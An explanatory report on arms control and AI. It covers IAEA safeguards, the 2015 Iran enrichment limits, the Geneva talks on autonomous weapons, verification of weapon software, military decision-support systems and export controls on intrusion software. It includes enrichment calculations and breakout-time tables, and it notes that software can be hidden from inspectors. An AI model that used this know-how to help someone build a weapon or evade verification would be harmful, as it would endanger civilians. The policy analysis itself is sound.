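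About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, which brings the total to nine countries. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty helped keep the number lower, as did American protection of allies and the cost of a weapons program.

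#### Safeguards as bookkeeping

The IAEA's inspections, called safeguards, work much like a financial audit. Each plant operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them by counting, weighing and sampling. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits. For each period, inspectors calculate:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

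The agency judges the result against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium, still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
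| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

A skilled weapons designer could build a bomb with less than these amounts, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Measurement error is a bigger problem in large plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If inspectors can measure this flow to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. They cannot rely on the annual balance alone, so they also monitor the process as it runs.

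Accounting can reveal a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples showed that it had done so several times. Inspectors cannot audit material they do not know about, however, and Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while its declared material passed inspection. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

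### Why countries let inspectors in

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept close inspection because nuclear technology is not widely integrated. Inspectors who visit an enrichment plant learn a lot about a country's ability to make a bomb but very little about its tanks, aircraft or other industries.

Their main evidence comes from records of talks between the United States and West Germany. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear companies, but they did not mention any danger to the rest of the country's defenses. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by letting it confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. That same year, an American official observed that governments could often locate nuclear plants on their own but usually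 needed inspectors to tell what went on inside.

This evidence supports the argument, but it concerns only West Germany, which depended on American protection and had little freedom to refuse. Other scholars explain the treaty by pressure from the two superpowers, or by the concessions that smaller countries won in return. Vaynman and Volpe reply that neither pressure nor concessions explain why such a bargain was possible over nuclear technology in particular. They also assume that knowledge of the nuclear sites themselves would do limited harm, which is less likely to hold for a country whose enemies want to bomb those sites.

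### The 2015 agreement with Iran

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not limit how much uranium a country may enrich. A country can therefore stay within the rules while it shortens the time it would need to make a bomb. By 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and, by American estimates, could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon in two or three months. In July 2015 Iran agreed to new limits with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The main ones were:

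- no more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of an old type, for ten years
- enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent, for 15 years
- a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, for 15 years

Iran also disabled a reactor that could have made plutonium for weapons and let inspectors monitor its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. These limits are an example of capability control because they applied regardless of what Iran intended to do with the uranium.

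The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. To turn F kilograms of starting material into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste takes

work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the starting material. If an old centrifuge does about 0.9 units of work a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550 units a year. The table shows what these centrifuges would need to make one significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment.

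| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work units | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,100 kg | 5,400 | 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.67 percent | 840 kg | 1,500 | 4 months |
| Enriched to 60 percent | 49 kg | 60 | 5 days |

(The waste is assumed to contain 0.3, 0.7 and 20 percent uranium-235 respectively.)

Most of the work of enriching uranium goes into the first few percent, so limiting Iran's centrifuges also required limiting its stockpile of enriched uranium. With 840 kilograms of reactor-grade uranium in storage, Iran could have made enough material for a bomb in four months without adding any centrifuges. The permitted stockpile was about a quarter of that amount. If Iran had used it all and made the rest from natural uranium, it would have needed about 4,400 units of enrichment work, which would have taken just under a year. Turning the uranium into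 a working weapon would have taken additional time.

#### From withdrawal to war

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. American critics objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles, and the United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. By the time Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, according to IAEA estimates reported in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). By the calculation above, this is enough for about nine bombs.

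UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, and in October Iran declared the agreement over. In November the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. A new war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again. Large-scale fighting has mostly stopped, but there is no settlement.

The IAEA still does not know what happened to the highly enriched uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, and that in the last quarter they visited only the Bushehr power station. They have never seen a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but the bombing began that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian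 enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. According to RFE/RL, Iran's security chief said in November that the country "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" and that it had told Russia, a possible destination for the uranium, of this decision.

The IAEA has asked Iran for "incremental steps" toward renewed access (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, but this objection has merit. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe for a country under threat of bombing, even with nuclear technology, where Vaynman and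 Volpe expect it to be mild.

While the parties observed it, the agreement kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. It collapsed because one party left, which no method of verification could have prevented.

### An atomic agency for AI?

Several leaders of AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have proposed an international body modeled on the IAEA. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons the model does not fit AI.

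The first is breadth of use. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and the technology's most important political use is the bomb. AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its military uses, such as helping officers make decisions, are not weapons. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, this breadth would make states less willing to accept inspections of AI than they were to accept inspections of nuclear plants.

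Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no input that governments can withhold the way they can withhold enriched uranium and plutonium. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Lilienthal's group made much the same point with its example of clay and iron.

Supporters of controls on computing power reply that advanced chips are such an input. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers already get restricted chips into China and Chinese companies will probably learn to make their own. Better algorithms can also substitute for chips. And if freely available models only slightly behind the best are good enough for most military work, controlling the best chips gives a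 government little control over military AI.

The contrast between chips and uranium is overstated. Uranium ore is fairly common, as the 1946 consultants knew. The ability to enrich it is scarce, but that is an industrial skill, like making chips, and Iran acquired it despite years of export controls. A better reason to doubt limits on chips is that their effect is harder to predict. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb changes little, so negotiators in 2015 could calculate how much warning their limits would give. A limit on chips gives less warning each time engineers learn to do more with the same number.

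Horowitz and Kahn's last reason is that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value. Even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, as engines and electricity did. They accept that a system far more capable than people might be an exception, but call the idea unproven. AI may also improve suddenly in particular fields while its overall progress is gradual. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

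Horowitz and Kahn would build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, instead of an atomic agency. Such bodies can make AI products safer, but they offer little to a government that fears a rival's secret program. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* views the nuclear precedent more favorably and suggests that a non-proliferation system may be the necessary foundation for governing AI, though it might work less well than it has for nuclear weapons. The paper finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is a serious obstacle to any agreement that would bind the United States and China themselves. It also considers an international monopoly, the solution that Lilienthal's group preferred.

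#### The warning from Atoms for Peace

International cooperation can also spread the technology it is meant to control. In his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use through a new agency, which became the IAEA. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programs. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Dodge and Hochberg fear that the world AI organization China has proposed would likewise help China catch up.

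The history supports a narrower warning than theirs. Canada supplied India's reactor before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use. Exporters tightened their rules after India's test. An AI agency that shared models or chips would run a similar risk, but one that only checked compliance with agreed limits would have much less technology to give away.

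Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise without any treaty. They cite estimates that the advantage over China could last five to ten years. Horowitz and Kahn also expect export controls to give the country that imposes them more time, but they think it is harder to decide how that country should use it.

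## Autonomous weapons: the attempt to control AI as a weapon system

An agency for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency is still only a proposal. In the longest-running official talks on military AI, states treat it as a conventional weapon. These talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure cruelly or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has 128 parties, which add a protocol for each kind of weapon, such as land mines or blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that join it.

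Experts first met on autonomous weapons in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts under temporary mandates that they have to renew. The group's 2023 mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reprints, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning it had to work out what an agreement might contain before anyone decided whether it would be binding. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

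### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The negotiators define these weapons by what they do. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December working draft, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons with other technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The definition does not mention AI, so applying it does not require deciding what counts as AI. It also covers some old weapons. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that weapons such as the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, have selected their own targets for decades.

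Small changes to the wording of the definition of an autonomous weapon can change which weapons it covers. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates argued in September 2025 over whether to add the word "identify". A land mine explodes when someone steps on it, without identifying that person, so adding the word would arguably exclude the simplest devices.

The draft also counts a weapon as autonomous even if the operator sets the parameters of the target, for instance by telling it to look for tanks. The version adopted in September 2026 adds an exception for cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the UN documents.

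Ukrainian drones can be hard to classify under this definition. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile" modules that steer a drone through its final approach if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Suppose a pilot picks out a truck, the link fails, and the drone follows the same truck and hits it. The drone probably falls outside the definition, because the pilot chose the target and when to attack. If the truck disappears under trees and the drone finds another one to attack, it meets the definition. The definition works well for judging an attack afterwards but is less useful for counting an arsenal, because the same drone can be autonomous on one flight and not on the next.

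### Banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

In a paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. An autonomous weapon could not attack an apartment block that had become a lawful target because enemy troops were firing from it, though a human gunner could. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behavior their users cannot predict.

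Treating people and equipment differently has a practical basis. A sensor can often recognize a tank by its shape and heat, but to tell whether a person is a soldier, a farmer, or a soldier trying to surrender, a machine must judge behavior and circumstances, which is much harder.

The December 2025 draft was more cautious. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. These prohibitions added little, since the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons of every kind. The draft's recommendations went further, calling on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and to ensure that a weapon can be switched off and cannot substantially change its own mission by learning in the field.

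Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that in the final week, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Removing design and development shifts the text from controlling the weapon system toward regulating its use. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons.

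### The precedent of blinding lasers

Supporters of a treaty have a precedent in the CCW. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before any army regularly used them, and 111 states had joined the protocol by May 2026. Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban a success so far.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans the use and transfer only of lasers designed to blind the naked eye permanently, even if blinding is just one of their combat functions. A range finder that could damage the eyes of someone looking into it remains legal, although armies must take feasible precautions against such accidents. Because the ban depends on a laser's purpose and not its power, the drafters did not have to predict how lasers would develop, and the wording still works after three decades of more powerful lasers.

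The Red Cross proposal borrows the design test but adds the necessary words "or used". A laser built to blind people needs a way to find and aim at eyes, which designers of a range finder have no reason to include, but a drone built to hunt tanks may need only further training on pictures of soldiers to hunt people. If a treaty covered only design, a government that used such a drone against people could truthfully say that it had bought an anti-tank weapon.

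Blinding lasers were also easy to give up. Armies kept their laser range finders and target designators, and had many other ways to disable enemy soldiers. Autonomy, by contrast, lets drones keep operating when jamming cuts them off from their pilots, a problem armies now face every day. The laser ban shows that states can write a workable rule based on a weapon's design purpose, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept such a rule for a weapon they want.

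### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from November 16, 2026, until the early hours of Saturday, November 21, to decide what to do with the experts' report. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts all 98 as supporters, though the legal news site Jurist describes them as states that either support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group and wanted a protocol drafted within a year.

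The United States and Russia were the main opponents of a binding treaty. The American government argued that a non-binding text would be easier to revise as technology and tactics change, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that well-used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing law was enough.

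| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states led by Austria | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

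The parties endorsed the experts' elements and told the group to turn them into a text in 2027 and 2028, but avoided the word "negotiate". In 2028 the group must recommend by consensus whether the text should become a binding protocol, so any one of the 128 parties can block the recommendation. Delegates at the November conference could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots thought it represented the lowest common denominator. The new mandate goes further than the old one, since the experts will now write an instrument instead of a list of its possible contents. But the hardest questions, what to ban and whether the ban will bind anyone, are no closer to being settled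 than they were in 2023.

The American case for a non-binding text is stronger than its critics admit. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether states comply with it, and that fear of retaliation matters far more. The American claim that no new limits are needed is weaker. Austria replies that without a common text, each government will interpret the law of war in its own way, and a state can hardly tell whether its rival is breaking a rule the rival has defined for itself.

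On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Since each party has a veto in the CCW, supporters could instead write their own treaty outside it, as governments did for land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. 日本時事新聞 objects that such a treaty would bind Japan but leave its neighbors' weapons unregulated. The land-mine ban gives this worry some support. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

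### The understanding between Trump and Xi

The United States and China, neither of which voted for negotiations, reached their own understanding in the same week. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule covers how AI is used and does not restrict either country's weapons, models or chips.

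Bessent gave two versions of the rule that differ in scope. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first wording would require a person's approval before a swarm could pick out a single truck, while the second would let the swarm destroy a whole column of trucks, provided a person had ordered the offensive. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

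The word "involved" is just as open to interpretation. Several air forces are developing uncrewed combat aircraft that would fly as wingmen, directed by a human pilot. The pilot would plainly be involved, but might be directing half a dozen aircraft at once. Wood and colleagues warn that as combat speeds up, armies may come to see human operators as a bottleneck and leave less and less to their judgment.

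Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, had already considered similar promises from a September summit, where the two presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Because these steps involve no verification or enforcement, Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of misunderstanding, rather than arms control. The same reasoning applies to the Shenzhen understanding. It follows a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check from outside whether the other is keeping to that agreement either.

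An unverified promise can still be useful. Neither government wants a machine's misreading of a radar screen to start a war, so each has a reason to keep the promise even if the other cannot check. That reason is strongest for nuclear weapons and large attacks, and much weaker for a drone over a trench, where waiting for a person's approval may mean losing the target.

### Checking the software in a weapon

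The Geneva drafts do not provide for inspectors. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, and the December 2025 draft only encouraged governments to exchange information about their reviews. Apart from controls on computing power, Lamberth and Scharre see three ways states could check on each other: inspecting a weapon's software, limiting its visible physical traits, and regulating how it behaves.

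Inspecting software has the usual drawback of revealing too much. Someone who knows how a drone recognizes tanks also knows how to disguise a tank from it. Researchers may eventually find a way to confirm that a program has an agreed property without revealing the program itself, but this would not solve the larger problem that the owner can change the software after the inspectors leave.

Suppose a state has 100,000 drones and has loaded forbidden software onto 1 percent of them. Inspectors who examine 300 drones at random will find at least one violation with a probability of

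1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This is a good chance for a modest amount of work. But if the state keeps the forbidden program on a memory stick until the inspectors leave, the inspectors will find nothing, even if they examine all 100,000. Inspections of missiles and enrichment plants are less vulnerable to this, because a government that wants to cheat after a visit must still spend months or years building something.

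One answer is to leave a device on each weapon that alerts the other side whenever the software changes. But Lamberth and Scharre point out that armies tend to update their weapons when they expect a war, so a harmless improvement could look like a breach and make the crisis worse. Such devices would also be hard to fit and maintain on weapons that an army buys by the thousand and loses within days.

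Another answer is to put the approved program into hardware, either in memory that nobody can rewrite or in a chip built to do only that task. A cheat would then have to replace parts in every weapon, which takes longer and leaves more evidence. But the owner could not make legitimate changes quickly either. In Ukraine, where both sides jam each other's drones, an army with fixed software would soon fall behind. Fixed hardware is more plausible for a few expensive systems, such as the missile launchers on a warship, than for cheap drones.

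#### Rules for behavior

States can regulate what a machine does without regulating the code that controls it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, including an agreed way for an armed one to signal that it is about to escalate. They take the idea from a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union meant to stop their warships from harassing or colliding with each other. A captain can see on radar whether an uncrewed ship is keeping its distance without knowing how its code works.

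Limits on behavior work only when other countries can see that behavior. A rival cannot observe what part AI plays in another country's nuclear command system. Autonomy is hard to see even on a battlefield. A drone that keeps attacking through heavy jamming might be choosing its own targets, or a pilot might be controlling it through a fiber-optic cable that unspools behind it. And because software governs behavior, an update could overnight change a fleet that has kept its distance for years.

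### A worked example: small armed drones

Physical traits such as size, weight and payload are harder to change than software, and inspectors can measure them. This makes Lamberth and Scharre's suggested ban on all small armed drones appealing. The table compares it with two narrower bans.

| | Small drone flown by a pilot | Small autonomous drones that attack tanks | Small autonomous drones that attack soldiers | What inspectors must examine |
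|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous attacks on people | Legal | Legal | Banned | Software, including the targets it recognizes |
| Ban on all autonomous attacks | Legal | Banned | Banned | Software |
| Ban on small armed drones | Banned | Banned | Banned | Size, weight and weapons |

The narrower a ban is, the more inspectors have to know about the software. To enforce a ban on small armed drones, they need little more than a scale and a look at what the drone carries. If the limit were 25 kilograms, an inspector could classify a 3-kilogram quadcopter with a grenade release in a minute.

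The ban would still miss some of what it was meant to stop. A swarm of 30-kilogram drones would be legal, and so would a depot full of unarmed camera drones, even though soldiers could fix explosives to them in an afternoon. Inspectors would also have to search for the explosives or the release mechanisms, which are small and easy to hide. The Allies faced a similar difficulty with German airliners in the 1920s, although converting an airliner into a bomber took more work.

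A ban on small armed drones would also take away a weapon that armies already depend on. Both sides in Ukraine use small piloted drones in very large numbers. Lamberth and Scharre observe that it may be easier to ban a weapon before armies have come to rely on it, and by that standard this ban is already late. Armies are more likely to accept a ban on autonomous attacks on people because they would lose less, but inspectors would find that ban the hardest to check.

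### Decision-support systems and the war in Iran

All the Geneva drafts concern weapons that act without an operator's intervention, but much military AI is not a weapon. Decision-support systems sort through satellite images, intercepted messages and other data, and recommend actions to commanders, including whom or what to attack. If a person approves each strike, the system falls outside the drafts' definition, however much that person relies on it.

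The American military used such a system, Palantir's Maven, in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people can work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets long before.

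One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in it is disputed. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

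Outdated intelligence can lead to civilian deaths even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA blamed on faulty maps and databases. The particular worry about AI decision support is that it can produce targets faster than people can check them. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened at Minab until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

Wood and colleagues describe two Israeli systems that raise the same issue. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to be a threat, using data such as their phone calls, social media connections and how often they move house. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel says that a human must approve every lethal or destructive action, and has compared its software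 to a glorified spreadsheet.

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person can and does disagree with the machine. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The Geneva experts recommend measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. The risk is at least as great with decision support, where the operator's main task is approving the machine's recommendations. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding also does not address this risk, since a person who approved a Maven target in a few seconds would count as involved.

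The law of war already requires commanders to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military. Another country would find it hard to verify any further limit on decision-support software. The software runs on ordinary office computers, with no distinctive size or shape to measure and no behavior that a rival can watch.

### Separate rules for each kind of system

Wood and colleagues conclude from the gap around decision support that nobody should try to regulate "AI" as such, in the military or anywhere else, because the word covers too many different things. They think policymakers should say which kind of system they mean, what it does and what can go wrong with it. The gap could also be an argument for broader rules on military AI.

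Wood and colleagues go through military systems one type at a time and ask whether an objection to one applies to the next. Facial recognition may confuse people of some ethnic groups more often than others. A program that monitors Russian radio traffic doesn't analyze faces, but it may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Software that recommends targets tempts people to hand over decisions about killing. For a missile that finds its own target within limits set by its operators, Wood and colleagues think the main concern is whether it works reliably. They question a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software learned from 800,000 images, which would make less than ten hours of film. The comparison is loose, because carefully chosen images can show far more variety than continuous film, but it illustrates the kind of question that people never get to when they debate AI in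 general.

Their case also fits the history of industrial weapons, in which states made separate rules for submarines, bombers and battleships but none for the engine. A practical difficulty is that rules take a long time to negotiate. The Geneva talks have spent twelve years on one kind of system without producing a rule. Separate negotiations on decision support, swarms and robot aircraft could each take as long, and companies would be selling new kinds of system before diplomats had finished negotiating rules for the old ones.

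The categories also overlap. Palantir's MetaConstellation, another of their examples, combines image recognition, language processing and automatic alerts in one product. The same general model can summarize intelligence and recommend targets, so whether a rule for one kind of system applies may depend on what the user is doing with it.

Wood and colleagues concede that it is seldom possible to tell from a system alone whether an army can use it lawfully, and that the circumstances and limits of its use usually matter more. They leave these out for reasons of length, but the concession suggests regulating use as much as controlling systems. An army might use a Lavender score to decide whom to investigate further or whom to bomb. A rule on how thoroughly people must check a machine's recommendation before using lethal force would cover both Maven and a drone that asks its pilot for permission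 to fire.

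## Software for cyberattack: from a list of controlled tools to general AI models

Inspectors can weigh a drone even if they cannot tell what its software does, but a cyberattack needs only software, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds. Governments have still tried to control some software, mainly by requiring a license to export it.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, because foreigners who used it could keep American intelligence agencies from reading their messages. Companies could generally export only weakened versions. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on idle computers.

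The limit on key length was easy to define and check, but it failed because banks, shops and eventually nearly everyone online needed strong encryption, and foreign companies could write it too. Campaigners also printed the source code of one program as a book, which they could legally send abroad. The government dropped most limits on commercial encryption in 2000, though some paperwork remained. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) shows that officials still reviewed mass-market programs with keys longer than 64 bits before releasing them from the strictest controls. In 2015, researchers also found that many browsers and websites still accepted the weak export keys, which left Americans exposed as well.

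### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. It had 41 members in 2015, including the United States and Russia. The members agree on changes to a common list each December, and each country then writes the list into its own law. In 2013 they added internet surveillance equipment and tools for "intrusion software". Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* describes the second category as spyware, also known as "state trojans" or "lawful malware".

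To count as intrusion software, a program had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that outside instructions could run.

The members did not restrict intrusion software itself, so a traveler with an infected phone was not an arms exporter. They restricted what surrounds it:

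- equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- software for developing or producing those products
- technology, meaning know-how, required to develop intrusion software

Security researchers objected that defenders need the same tools as attackers. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester has to try to defeat a protection to learn whether it works.

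The American draft of May 2015 confirmed these fears. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, wrote that the entry included penetration-testing products and proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities. Exporters would need a license for every country except Canada. By default, the bureau would deny a license for any product that included or supported zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

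Under the draft, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's program and wrote a demonstration of it could have needed a license to explain the demonstration privately to the company. Explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office could also have required a license, because American law can treat that as an export. Publishing it would have required none, since the rules don't cover published information. The draft would therefore have put a heavier burden on private reporting to the company, the most careful way to disclose a flaw, than on publication.

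The bureau received almost 300 comments. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sorts the objections into three groups: the entries covered more than the negotiators intended, licensing burdened legitimate business, and the limit on know-how could cripple research. American officials decided they could not fix the problem in their own regulation, so they dropped the draft and asked the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text.

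### From the tool to its user

In December 2017 the members narrowed the entries on equipment and software to "command and control" tools, to focus on products that an attacker could use maliciously. They also exempted know-how exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and products that only provide basic software updates.

The United States added the revised entry to its rules in October 2021, and the change took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The bureau kept the tools on its control list but allowed most exports without an individual license, depending on who would receive the product and why. The table shows how the rule applies to one penetration-testing product.

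| Recipient | Individual license |
|---|---|
| A private company in Germany | Not needed |
| A private company in Israel | Not needed |
| An Israeli government agency | Needed, except for some work on cyber incidents |
| A private company in China | Needed, except for favored users such as banks, or for reporting flaws and responding to incidents |
| Anyone the seller has reason to know will use it on systems without the owner's permission | Needed |

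The product is the same in every row. The negotiators began by describing a tool and ended, in the American version, with something close to the purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A purpose criterion is harder to enforce for software, because chemical inspectors can return to a factory and compare its records with its stocks, while an exporter has to judge the buyer at the time of sale, and the buyer can copy the product afterwards. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the rule still imposed compliance costs on the security community.

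Licensing gave governments some power over spyware companies. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export license of the Milan firm Hacking Team. But governments can still license sales to customers they approve of. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed the export of Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

### General models that can attack networks

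Both versions of the Wassenaar entry were written for tools designed to break into computers. In 2026, tests showed that AI models built for general work can carry out attacks themselves.

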